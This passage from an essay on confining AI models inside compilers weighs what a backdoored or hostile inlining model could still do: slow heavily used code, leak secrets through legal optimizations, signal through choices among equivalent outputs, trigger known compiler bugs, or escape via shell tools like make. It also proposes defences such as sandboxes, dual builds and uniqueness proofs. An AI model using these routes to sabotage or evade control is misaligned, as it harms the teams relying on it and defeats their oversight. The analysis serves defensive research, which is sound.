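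The disagreement over toolchains is smaller than it first appears. The essay accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains but is a poor fit for chatbots, and it names verified software as one of the most valuable uses. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. The world-model objection is weakest inside a compiler, where people wrote the rules, and becomes stronger once a tool's effects depend on hardware, a network or other people.

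### The worst a hostile model could do in a compiler

A team that downloads a pretrained inlining model can't easily tell whether somebody has tampered with it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Tests on ordinary programs would then show nothing unusual. A confined policy is attractive because its safety doesn't depend on finding the backdoor.

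If the compiler meets the four conditions, the attacker can't use the model to add a function, contact a server or change the result of a correct program. With a hostile model that writes code freely, all of these are possible unless a checker or reviewer catches them. The confined model can still do three kinds of damage:

- It can make programs slower or larger, within any limits that the compiler sets.
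- It can waste compile time, again within limits.
- It can choose legal optimizations that leak secrets or expose dormant errors in the source code.

An attacker can make poor performance expensive by slowing a heavily used function. Suppose a company runs a service on 1,000 servers and one function takes 20% of the processing time. A poisoned model that performs well on every benchmark but makes this function half as fast would raise total processing time by 20%, so the company would need 200 more servers. Engineers who measured the service with and without the model would notice the slowdown and could return to the hand-written heuristic, but they might not take that measurement if the model had done well in every earlier test.

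A model can also convey information through its choice among equivalent outputs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the model can convey at most one bit by choosing whether to answer or decline.

These limits hold only if the compiler has no relevant bugs. An ordinary heuristic triggers a rare miscompilation bug by accident, but an attacker who knew of the bug could train a model to trigger it in a particular program. Developers who postpone fixing a bug because it rarely occurs assume that nobody is trying to trigger it. An attacker could also train a model to exploit flaws in the interface between the compiler and the model. For example, release builds of LLVM normally don't check the eviction mask.

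Restricting the model to semantics-preserving transformations doesn't remove the need for other defences. A team can build important programs twice, once with the model and once with the hand-written heuristic, and compare the two versions on the same tests. For code that handles secrets or protects against attacks, the team can turn the model off and accept slightly slower code.

### Agents with a shell or network access

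A safe compiler interface restricts only what a model does through that interface. A coding agent that must choose passes from a safe list, but can also use a shell, could still edit the source code, change the build settings or replace the compiler. With network access, it could also download and run other programs or send the source code elsewhere.

A short list of tools is safe only if each tool is harmless with every input the model can give it. Zhang and colleagues describe CompileAgent, which builds entire software projects with command-line tools such as `git` and `make`. They place it among systems that select from predefined options, a design they consider inherently safe. But `make` runs whatever commands a project's build file contains, and the agent may have just downloaded that file. The agent therefore chooses among a few tools that can do a practically unlimited number of things.

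Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricting AI to tools is unstable because a simple loop turns a tool into an agent. Someone asks the tool for the best next action, carries it out and asks again. This is a good objection to relying on a model's lack of autonomy. But COMPILOT already runs its model in a loop, and every proposal still has to pass Tiramisu's legality check, which looping doesn't let the model bypass. The danger comes when someone connects the loop to a less restricted tool.

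Even COMPILOT's interface lets some invalid proposals reach the Tiramisu compiler. Merouani and colleagues list compiler crashes among the feedback the model receives, and explain that they usually occur when the system's rules fail to catch an invalid proposal. These crashes were accidental, but a hostile model could look for crashes that do more than stop the compiler.

Engineers can reduce this risk by running the compiler in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to the network and to all but a few files. The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base. If the agent also needs to write code, it can do so in a separate sandbox, and a checker or a person can review the changes before they reach the main project.

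### How much of the work the design could cover

Critics can fairly say that the design works best where there is least to gain. Better inlining usually saves a few percent, while most people who use coding agents want new features and bug fixes. Bao halved costs, and that result and the progress in proof search suggest that a checked choice can sometimes be worth much more. But both depend on a precise reference for what counts as correct.

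Supporters hope that AI will make such references easier to write. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI to infer formal specifications from old code and its tests. A person would still have to review the result. For example, a model might infer from `days_in_february` that every fourth year is a leap year, and so turn the bug into a requirement.

A more modest use is to divide a large job into confined and unconfined parts. Suppose moving a program to a new library changes 2,000 lines, and 1,900 of those changes are renamings and other refactorings. A model can choose the refactorings and let the IDE carry them out. If the team trusts the IDE, a reviewer can concentrate on the 100 lines the model wrote itself. Those lines still need careful reading, because a hostile model could do damage with only one of them.
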